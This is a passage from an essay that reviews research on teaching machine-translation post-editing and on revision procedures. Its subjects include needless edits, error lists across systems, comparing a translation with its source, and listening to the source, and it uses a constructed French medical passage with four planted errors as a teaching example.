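Post-editors also have to know when to leave a sentence alone. *Towards acquiring post-editing abilities through research-informed practical tasks* (Pavlović and Antunović, 2021) treats this as a separate skill and proposes exercises for it. In one, students edit the machine translation of a washing-machine manual twice. The first time, the client is a retailer who only wants to know whether to stock the product. The second time, the manual will go to customers, and a mistake could have legal consequences. The class then compares what each version needed. The teacher could also give students sets of texts that show a raw translation beside lightly and fully edited versions, with comments.

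Pavlović and Antunović based these exercises on an experiment with 44 Croatian translation students who had no training in post-editing. They did not test the exercises, so the results don't show whether training helps. The students edited Google's Croatian translation of a 288-word medical summary and could correct only what they were certain was wrong. Even so, about 40% of their 2,123 edits were unnecessary. Two-thirds of the unnecessary edits made no difference to quality, 19% improved the text, 10% made it less suitable and 3% introduced an error.

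Pavlović and Antunović found that students who made more unnecessary edits tended to miss slightly fewer real errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.32). They had expected the opposite, on the assumption that students miss real errors because they are busy polishing. Perhaps the more diligent students made more edits of every kind. A correlation between students doesn't show what would happen if one student learned to edit less, but it gives no support to the hope that cutting needless edits would by itself free attention for meaning. A course that taught restraint could even do harm if it made students reluctant to change sentences that needed it, so any test of these exercises would have to count both necessary and unnecessary edits.

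The manual exercise might help with meaning less directly. Students can leave a clumsy phrase in the retailer's copy but must remove it from the customer's. They must correct a reversed instruction in both, so a student who does the exercise properly would see that errors of meaning are the ones that always need correcting.

By the end of the experiment, the students had found about 70% of the errors, with little difference between errors of meaning and the rest. This result is probably too favourable, because Pavlović and Antunović drew up their list of 41 errors from passages that at least one student had edited, so it left out any error that all 44 students overlooked. The Hungarian study suggests that such errors are mostly smooth mistranslations. Some students also thought that correct wording was wrong, such as the machine's translation of "randomised controlled trials", and they had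 no access to dictionaries or the internet to check it.

### Post-editing legends

Texts full of local customs and old words give a machine many chances to produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. Mastela and Łoboda (2023), in *Machine translation and culture-bound texts in translator education*, had master's students in Poland post-edit English machine translations of two Polish legends and judge how comprehensible and accurate they were. The machine translated *dziad*, which can be a scornful name for an old man or a beggar, as "grandfather". The English reads normally, but a student who knows the story will see at once that the character should be a beggar.

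One group did the task before a course on translating such texts, and another group did it afterward. Mastela and Łoboda report noticeable differences between the groups in language awareness and in the speed and quality of their post-editing. But the groups consisted of different students, and the earlier group was not yet familiar with machine translation or with the more advanced software that translators use. The course taught translation, and post-editing was the test. If the course did help, it was probably because the students had learned more about the texts, much as knowing the subject probably helped the language-technology researchers. That knowledge would be useful whichever machine produced the draft, but not necessarily for a different kind of text, such as an air-conditioner manual.

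### Explaining every edit

Some teachers recommend that students write down a reason for each change. In class, students would fill in a table with the machine's wording, their own wording and a sentence of explanation, which the teacher or another student would then check. A student who replaced "before the operation" with "prior to surgery" might find no good reason for the change, so the method should reduce needless edits.

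A record of every edit to the leaflet would have no entry for "must be stopped", because missed errors are in the sentences a student did not change. The exercise can help with fluent errors only if students also have to justify the sentences they leave alone, for example by writing down what the French means in each one. Mihalache and Varela Salinas's recommendation, which is untested, covers both the changes students make and the sentences they accept.

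*Post-Editing Skills in a Tech-Savvy World* (Engliana and Ekarina, 2026) comes close to the method but does not test it. Five Indonesian students training to be English teachers post-edited Google's translation of an English text about tourism, in which the researchers had already identified 16 difficult points. The students then had up to two weeks to answer 18 written questions about how they had handled those points.

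One student turned "fish-and-chip wrapping" into plastic waste, and a "caravan site" into an illegal car park. Both read easily in Indonesian, but the second adds an accusation that isn't in the English. Another student changed the claim that tourists "can really make a difference" into one about creating a new breakthrough. The students made all these changes deliberately, to suit Indonesian readers or to strengthen the point, and the questions came too late to prevent them. The study had no group that edited without explaining, so it can't show whether having to explain affected anyone's editing. For future teaching, Engliana and Ekarina recommend a curriculum that starts from machine output and trains students to find, classify and correct its errors.

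Students may also become good at giving reasons without getting better at finding errors. A student who believes that "turn to" means "move to" could write a sincere justification for keeping the machine's version. The written reason would at least show the teacher the false belief, which a finished translation doesn't.

### Teaching the public to use machine translation

Most people who use machine translation will never take a course in post-editing. Teaching machine-translation literacy has the more modest aim of showing them when a machine translation is good enough, what can go wrong and how to get help. Kóbor and Szlávik note that even young beginners now use machine translation for homework, often without their teachers' knowledge, and look up single words in it as if it were an infallible dictionary. They think preparing students for this is more sensible than forbidding it, and want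 to encourage what O'Brien and Ehrensberger-Dow (2020) call "healthy scepticism". Kóbor (2023), in *Gépi fordítás (nem csak) a fordítóképzésekben*, likewise argues that teaching should take account of learners who used machine translation long before any translator training.

Being more sceptical does not by itself help people identify the faulty translations. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, participants working without help sent 51% of the faulty translations and 27% of the good ones to a bilingual reviewer. At those rates, an office with 100 translations, ten of them faulty, would send about five faulty ones and 24 good ones for review. If a lesson made the staff more suspicious of every translation and raised both rates by 20 points, they would catch about seven faulty translations but also send about 42 good ones. Catching two more errors at the expense of 18 more needless reviews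 could be worthwhile for hospital instructions but not for a lunch menu.

A lesson might do better by changing what people use the machine for. Someone who has learned never to send a dosage without a bilingual colleague's approval doesn't need to spot the errors themselves. Simple rules like this could also help people who can't read one of the two languages, for whom lists of typical errors are of little use. The museum game described earlier was partly meant to teach such caution, but the only sign that it changed attitudes was that visitors who had seen misleading errors were very slightly less willing to use the translator again. The study did not track how they used translations afterwards.

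To test literacy teaching properly, researchers would need to give people translations that vary in quality and importance, and let them use each one, reject it or ask for help. A questionnaire about trust would not be enough, because people can doubt machines in general and still accept every sentence that reads well.

### When the next system makes different errors

A list of typical errors is useful only to the extent that the machine a student uses later makes those errors. Zhang and Torres-Hostench collected errors in a pilot study, but Google changed its system before their course began, and the errors changed too. They had to make sure that the errors they taught still occurred in the new output.

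All three courses that tested performance used Google Translate, and none tested students on a different system. Zhang and Torres-Hostench repeated the same sentences, while Kóbor and Szlávik used a different text from the same magazine. The results are therefore evidence that students can learn to find a given system's errors, at least for a few days or until the end of the semester. They don't show whether the skill lasts longer or carries over to a language model.

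Whether a list of errors stays useful as the technology changes probably depends on which errors are on it. Some are quirks of one technology. In the Croatian experiment, the machine translated a "study-based register" as a "study-based study", a kind of repetition that Pavlović and Antunović consider typical of neural systems. A better system could make it useless for students to look for such repetitions. Other errors come from the difficulty of the source text. Yamada's students had trouble with "turned to" in both the statistical and the neural translation, so a lesson on that phrase would have stayed useful after the change of system.

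Checks are likely to stay useful longer than examples of errors. The instruction "Compare every name, number and negation with the source" applies to any system, and in Zhang and Torres-Hostench's course the advice on names, which took this form, worked for every trained student. Such a check remains valid even when a new system seldom gets names wrong, but it still takes time, and a student who finds nothing in fifty sentences may stop doing it.

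If readers look mainly for the errors they expect, training students to find six types of error could also make them less likely to notice a seventh. Zhang and Torres-Hostench tested only the types they had taught, so their study could not have shown this effect. Kóbor and Szlávik's categories covered every kind of error, but their students still missed the fluent mistranslations, so a longer list is not an obvious remedy.

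Language models can give each user a different translation for the same prompt, as Mihalache and Varela Salinas found with ChatGPT in a single class. A teacher who prepares a handout on one model's errors therefore can't be sure that the students' own translations will contain them, and a new prompt may change the errors again.

An experiment on transfer would not be very difficult. One group would practise on the errors of one system, while a second spent the same hours translating without a machine. Both would then edit output from that system and another, with errors planted in each. The planted errors would include types the course had taught and types it had not, and the texts would contain plenty of correct sentences to show whether students had merely become suspicious. The researchers would repeat the test with new texts after several months. Asking students to fix the errors they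 had missed would also show whether the course had improved their knowledge of the language or the way they read.

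## Ways of reading that force a check of meaning

A course can teach reviewers which errors to expect, but they still have to decide which sentences to check. If a fixed procedure requires them to compare every sentence with the source, they will also check the ones that read smoothly.

Most experiments on such procedures concern the revision of human translations. Robert (2014), in *La relecture unilingue*, compares the four procedures that are most common on the Belgian market:

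- reading the translation alone, and looking at the source only when something seems wrong;
- comparing the translation with the source;
- comparing the two, then reading the translation alone;
- reading the translation alone, then comparing the two.

### Four errors in one passage

The passage below is constructed, with one planted error in each sentence.

> Source text: *Ne retirez pas le pansement avant la visite de contrôle. Prenez un comprimé toutes les huit heures, soit trois par jour. L'infirmière préviendra le chirurgien si la fièvre persiste. Vous ressentirez peut-être une gêne en marchant.*
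>
> Machine translation: *Remove the dressing before your follow-up visit. Take one tablet every six hours, or three a day. The surgeon will notify the nurse if the fever persists. You may feel embarrassed when walking.*

According to the French text, patients should not remove the dressing and should take a tablet every eight hours. The nurse will notify the surgeon, and *gêne* here means discomfort.

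| Planted error | Reading the translation alone | Comparing with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Lost negation ("Remove the dressing") | Survives, because the instruction is plausible | *Ne ... pas* exposes it |
| Changed number ("six hours") | Exposed if the reader does the sum | *Huit* exposes it |
| Swapped agents ("The surgeon will notify the nurse") | Probably survives | Exposed if the reader checks who notifies whom |
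| Wrong word sense ("embarrassed") | Probably exposed, because the word is odd here | Exposed if the reader knows both senses of *gêne* |

Someone who reads just the English can catch the wrong number only because the sentence states the dose in two ways. A tablet every six hours is four a day, not three. The reader still needs the French to tell which number is wrong. Without "or three a day", this error would be as easy to miss as the lost negation.

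Comparing the two versions can expose all four errors, but a rough comparison might miss some. Both versions of the third sentence contain a nurse, a surgeon and a persistent fever, so a reviewer who checks only that the same things appear in both will accept it. A reviewer who asks a specific question about each sentence, such as who does what to whom, would be less likely to accept it. A reviewer reading only for grammar and style would probably catch "embarrassed" at most, and might change "or three a day" to "three times daily" without noticing the contradiction.

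### What comparing with the source adds

Robert tested the four procedures with 16 professional revisers working from Dutch into French. Each revised four student translations of press releases, about 500 words long, using a different procedure for each. They had no time limit and thought aloud as they worked. Nine specialists had agreed on the errors beforehand. Robert counted an error as noticed if the reviser corrected it, tried to correct it, or showed in speech or keystrokes that they had seen it.

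| Procedure | Accuracy errors noticed | Accuracy errors corrected | Language errors corrected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation alone | 31% | 18% | 37% | 20 min 33 s |
| Against the source | 59% | 46% | 41% | 26 min 43 s |
| Against the source, then alone | 66% | 54% | 44% | 34 min 3 s |
| Alone, then against the source | 55% | 42% | 48% | 31 min 30 s |

"Language" here includes how well the text suits its readers. Comparing the texts raised the share of accuracy errors that revisers corrected from 18% to 46%, a significant improvement. It took about six minutes longer on average, but that difference was not significant.

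Robert had expected revisers to correct language better when they read the translation alone, because they would have only one text to attend to. They corrected slightly fewer language errors than when they compared the translation with the source, though none of the differences in language correction is significant. The experiment therefore gives no sign that checking the meaning takes attention away from the wording.

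Revisers who read only the translation could check the source whenever they had a doubt. They noticed fewer than a third of the accuracy errors, so they evidently had doubts too rarely. They corrected only 58% of the accuracy errors they noticed, versus 78% when they compared the two texts throughout. Some may have reworded an odd phrase without checking the source.

Even with a full comparison, the revisers left 54% of the accuracy errors uncorrected and showed no sign of noticing about three-quarters of those. Some may have misunderstood the Dutch, but they were professionals, so it seems more likely that they often read both sentences without noticing the conflict. A procedure can make reviewers look at the source, but it doesn't ensure that they compare it closely with the translation.

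Robert and Van Waes (2014), in *Selecting a translation revision procedure*, analysed these procedures further. They found no significant differences between the three that include a comparison, and concluded that among them "the choice is free". But with only 16 revisers, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of eight points from a second reading. Robert also cautions that her statistical test did not separate the effect of the procedure from those of the particular reviser and text.

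Brunette, Gagnon and Hine had reached a similar result in 2005, against their own expectations. They wanted a faster way to revise, and had hoped that an experienced reviser who knew the subject could work without the source. According to Ipsen and Dam's summary in *Translation Revision* (2016), translators revised 23 translations against the source, and revised the same translations without it some days later. Revising against the source produced more real corrections and more accurate, more readable texts. The researchers called reading the translation alone "an irrational practice, even less helpful than no revision".

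This verdict may be too harsh, because revisers missed many errors and introduced many new ones under both procedures, and they introduced fewer new ones when they read the translation alone. But they had seen the source a few days before, which should have helped them when they worked without it. That makes the poor result for reading the translation alone more convincing.

Some writers on translation nevertheless recommend revising mainly by reading the translation. Daniel Gile, quoted by Robert, argues that a conscientious translator has already checked the meaning. He makes exceptions for critical texts, translators unknown to the reviser, and translations that read badly. By this reasoning, a machine translation needs to be checked against the source, because no translator has checked its meaning.

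### Which text to read first

A reviewer who compares two texts still has to read one of them first. Brian Mossop, who wrote the textbook *Revising and Editing for Translators*, recommends reading each sentence of the translation before the matching sentence of the source. Otherwise, as Ipsen and Dam quote him, the source's wording "may get in the way of your target-language judgments". He also advises reading the whole translation first, so that the reviser sees the text as its users will. According to Robert, Mossop acknowledges that he bases his advice on logic because experiments are lacking.

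There is also an argument for reading the source first. A reviewer who has just read "You may feel embarrassed" may then understand *gêne* as embarrassment, whereas one who starts with the French has to form their own idea of the sentence. However, the little evidence there is favours Mossop's order.

Ipsen and Dam had nine final-semester students and recent graduates revise a Danish translation of a 514-word Spanish advertisement for a mobile operator. The translation contained 45 errors, and the revisers had 40 minutes. They could work however they liked, and described their procedure in an interview afterwards. Five started with the translation, either as a whole or sentence by sentence, and the other four started with the source. The next table gives the average share of errors each group noticed, calculated from the individual scores.

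| Errors | Began with the translation | Began with the source |
|---|---|---|
| All (45) | 59% | 41% |
| Transfer of meaning (8) | 65% | 31% |
| Language (31) | 60% | 45% |

All five revisers who began with the translation noticed more errors than any of the four who began with the source. The gap was widest for errors of meaning, even though starting with the source might have been expected to help there. One exceptional reviser in the translation-first group noticed 80% of all errors, but the other four still found 59% of the errors of meaning.

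The revisers chose their own procedures, though, so the better ones may simply have preferred to begin with the translation. Ipsen and Dam noticed this pattern only after looking at the results, and they present it as something for other researchers to test. An earlier study by Künzli, which Robert describes, found that the order mattered in only one of three texts, where the revisers who began with the source did worse.

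The three best revisers in Ipsen and Dam's study read the translation, consulted the source only when in doubt, and then read the translation alone once more. Robert's results suggest that this is a poor method. It may have helped that their software displayed each Spanish sentence beside the Danish one. Robert's revisers had the source on paper and the translation on a screen, so they had to find the matching passage each time they checked. Reviewers may consult the source more often when it takes only a glance, but neither study tested this.

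### Meaning first, then form

Mihalache and Varela Salinas, whose students corrected every style error but few errors of tense, recommend two separate passes:

1. Check the terminology, the tenses and the transfer of meaning.
2. Correct the typography and punctuation, and smooth the style.

They recommend this procedure without having tested it. They also suggest a pass for tenses alone, in which students check each verb against the dates and periods in the text. In the constructed passage, the first pass would cover all four planted errors before the reviewer made any edits.

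Checking meaning before polishing the wording could help for two reasons. If reviewers run out of time, they will have skipped the polishing rather than the check of meaning. They also can't feel they have dealt with a sentence just because they improved its wording. But clumsy phrases are hard to ignore, and many reviewers would probably fix them during the first pass anyway.

Robert's experiment offers some indirect evidence on the order of the passes. Revisers corrected 54% of accuracy errors when they first compared the translation with the source, and 42% when they first read the translation alone. For language errors, the figures were 44% and 48%. Revisers corrected more errors of each kind when the pass suited to it came first, perhaps because they put most of their effort into that pass. This is only a hint, because the differences are not significant and the revisers were looking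 for every kind of error in both passes.

Mossop's ideal procedure, as Robert describes it, orders the passes differently. The reviser first reads the translation alone for logic and style, then compares it with the source, and then reads it again for grammar, punctuation, consistent terminology and any mistakes introduced along the way. The reviser also checks the numbers separately. This is the most specific check in either procedure, and it would catch "six hours" even in a sentence that didn't repeat the dose. Separate checks for negations and for who does what would work the same way, but neither procedure includes them.

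Both procedures end with a reading of the translation alone, so errors introduced during that reading can go unnoticed. Suppose the reviewer has correctly restored "The nurse will notify the surgeon if the fever persists" and then, in the last reading, shortens it to "The nurse will notify the surgeon of any fever". The new sentence is neater but omits the condition that the fever persists. A reviewer could catch such errors by checking every sentence changed in the last reading against the source again.

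### Hearing the source text

Reviewers can also take in the whole source by listening to it, because a recording plays every word at a steady pace. Ciobanu, Ragni and Secară tried this in 2019 with five professional translators and six trainees, who revised the English translation of a French financial report of about 300 words. The translation contained 33 errors, including ten accuracy errors. Five of the eleven participants could have a synthetic voice read each French segment aloud, and they did so for nearly every segment. The other six worked in silence.

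The listeners corrected an average of 66% of the text's ten accuracy errors, compared with 37% for the silent group. Four of the five listeners corrected at least six, while only one of the six silent revisers did. The two groups corrected almost the same share of fluency errors (52% and 51%), and the listeners did somewhat better on style (70% against 61%). Chance is an unlikely explanation for the listeners' lead on accuracy, since fewer than one in a hundred ways of dividing these 11 people into groups of five and six would give them one as large. However, a single short text is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

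A reviewer who listens to the source can keep their eyes on the translation. In the constructed passage, the reviewer would hear *huit* while looking at "six". This might explain why listening helped with accuracy but hardly at all with fluency, where the French is no help.

Results were less encouraging in *Error Annotation in Post-Editing Machine Translation* (Brockmann, Wiesinger and Ciobanu, 2022), where 17 students marked and corrected errors in Google's German translation of scenes from a stage play. They worked on the first of four parts in silence and listened to both the English and the German while working on the last. The share of errors they failed to mark fell from 52% to 46%, but the share of their marks that were wrong rose from 21% to 34%.

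It isn't clear that the sound caused either change. Everyone worked in silence first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the last part. The rise in wrong marks could be partly because the last part contained only 45 errors, while the first had 91. The students made almost the same number of marks in both parts (492 in the first and 487 in the last), and people who keep marking at the same rate will be wrong more often when there are fewer errors to find.

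*L'impacte de l'ús de text a veu (TTS)*, by Ciobanu, Rios and colleagues, reports a larger eye-tracking experiment from 2024 in which 21 participants post-edited machine translations from English into German with and without a synthetic voice. With the voice, participants looked at both texts for longer and worked substantially more slowly, but the quality of the translations did not change significantly. If the quality measure combined every kind of error, it could have hidden a gain in accuracy alone, but the extra looking time is not evidence of such a gain. Fourteen of the 21 still preferred to work with the voice, which is another case of people liking an aid that did not measurably improve their work.

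### Time, fatigue and needless edits

At the speeds in Robert's experiment, a 5,000-word text would take almost three and a half hours to read without the source, about four and a half to compare with it, and more than five and a half to compare and then reread. Thinking aloud probably slowed the revisers down, so ordinary work should be faster. Comparing still seems a better use of time than rereading afterwards. It added 30% to the time and 28 points to the correction rate for accuracy errors, while rereading added another 27% to the time and only eight points to the rate.

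Fatigue could change these proportions in long texts. The texts in these experiments were about 500 words or shorter, and Robert's revisers had a five-minute break after each one. Complacency could also change the proportions, especially with a machine translation that contains fewer errors than the student translations Robert used. It might help to start by checking the content where errors would be most dangerous, such as doses and prohibitions, but none of these experiments tried it.

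More passes also give a reviewer more chances to make needless changes. The Government of Canada's *A procedure for self-revision* recommends asking "What needs to be improved?" instead of "Can this be improved?", because any text can be improved with enough time. This should restrain a reviewer who likes to polish, but it doesn't help them catch the error in "Remove the dressing before your follow-up visit". A reviewer who hasn't looked at the French would see nothing that needs improving.

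Brunette and colleagues found more new errors when revisers compared the text with the source than when they didn't. Comparison could also limit needless edits by showing that an unusual phrase is right, but this effect, if it exists, didn't outweigh whatever led revisers to change more.

### When there is no translation to compare

A summary doesn't match its original sentence by sentence, so a reviewer would have to compare the two in both directions. Finding the passage in the original behind each claim in the summary exposes invented or distorted claims. To catch omissions, the reviewer lists what the summary has to include from the original and looks for each item. It makes sense to write the list before reading the summary, because a missing warning won't look like a gap in a text that is supposed to leave most things out.

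A reviewer of an answer to an open question needs a different check for each kind of claim, such as opening the cited article to check a reference or redoing the calculation to check a total. Reading the answer alone would work about as well as reading a translation without its source. The reviewer could spot contradictions and odd words, but not a false statement that fits the context.

Reviewers could also write down their own answer before reading the machine's, and then compare the two. This gives only partial protection, since the pathologists described earlier worked in this order and still sometimes gave up a correct judgement.

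These substitutes are adapted from what works in translation, and none of the revision experiments above tested them. The question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues came closest, because evaluators could check the model's argument against the passage, but they had too little time to do so thoroughly.
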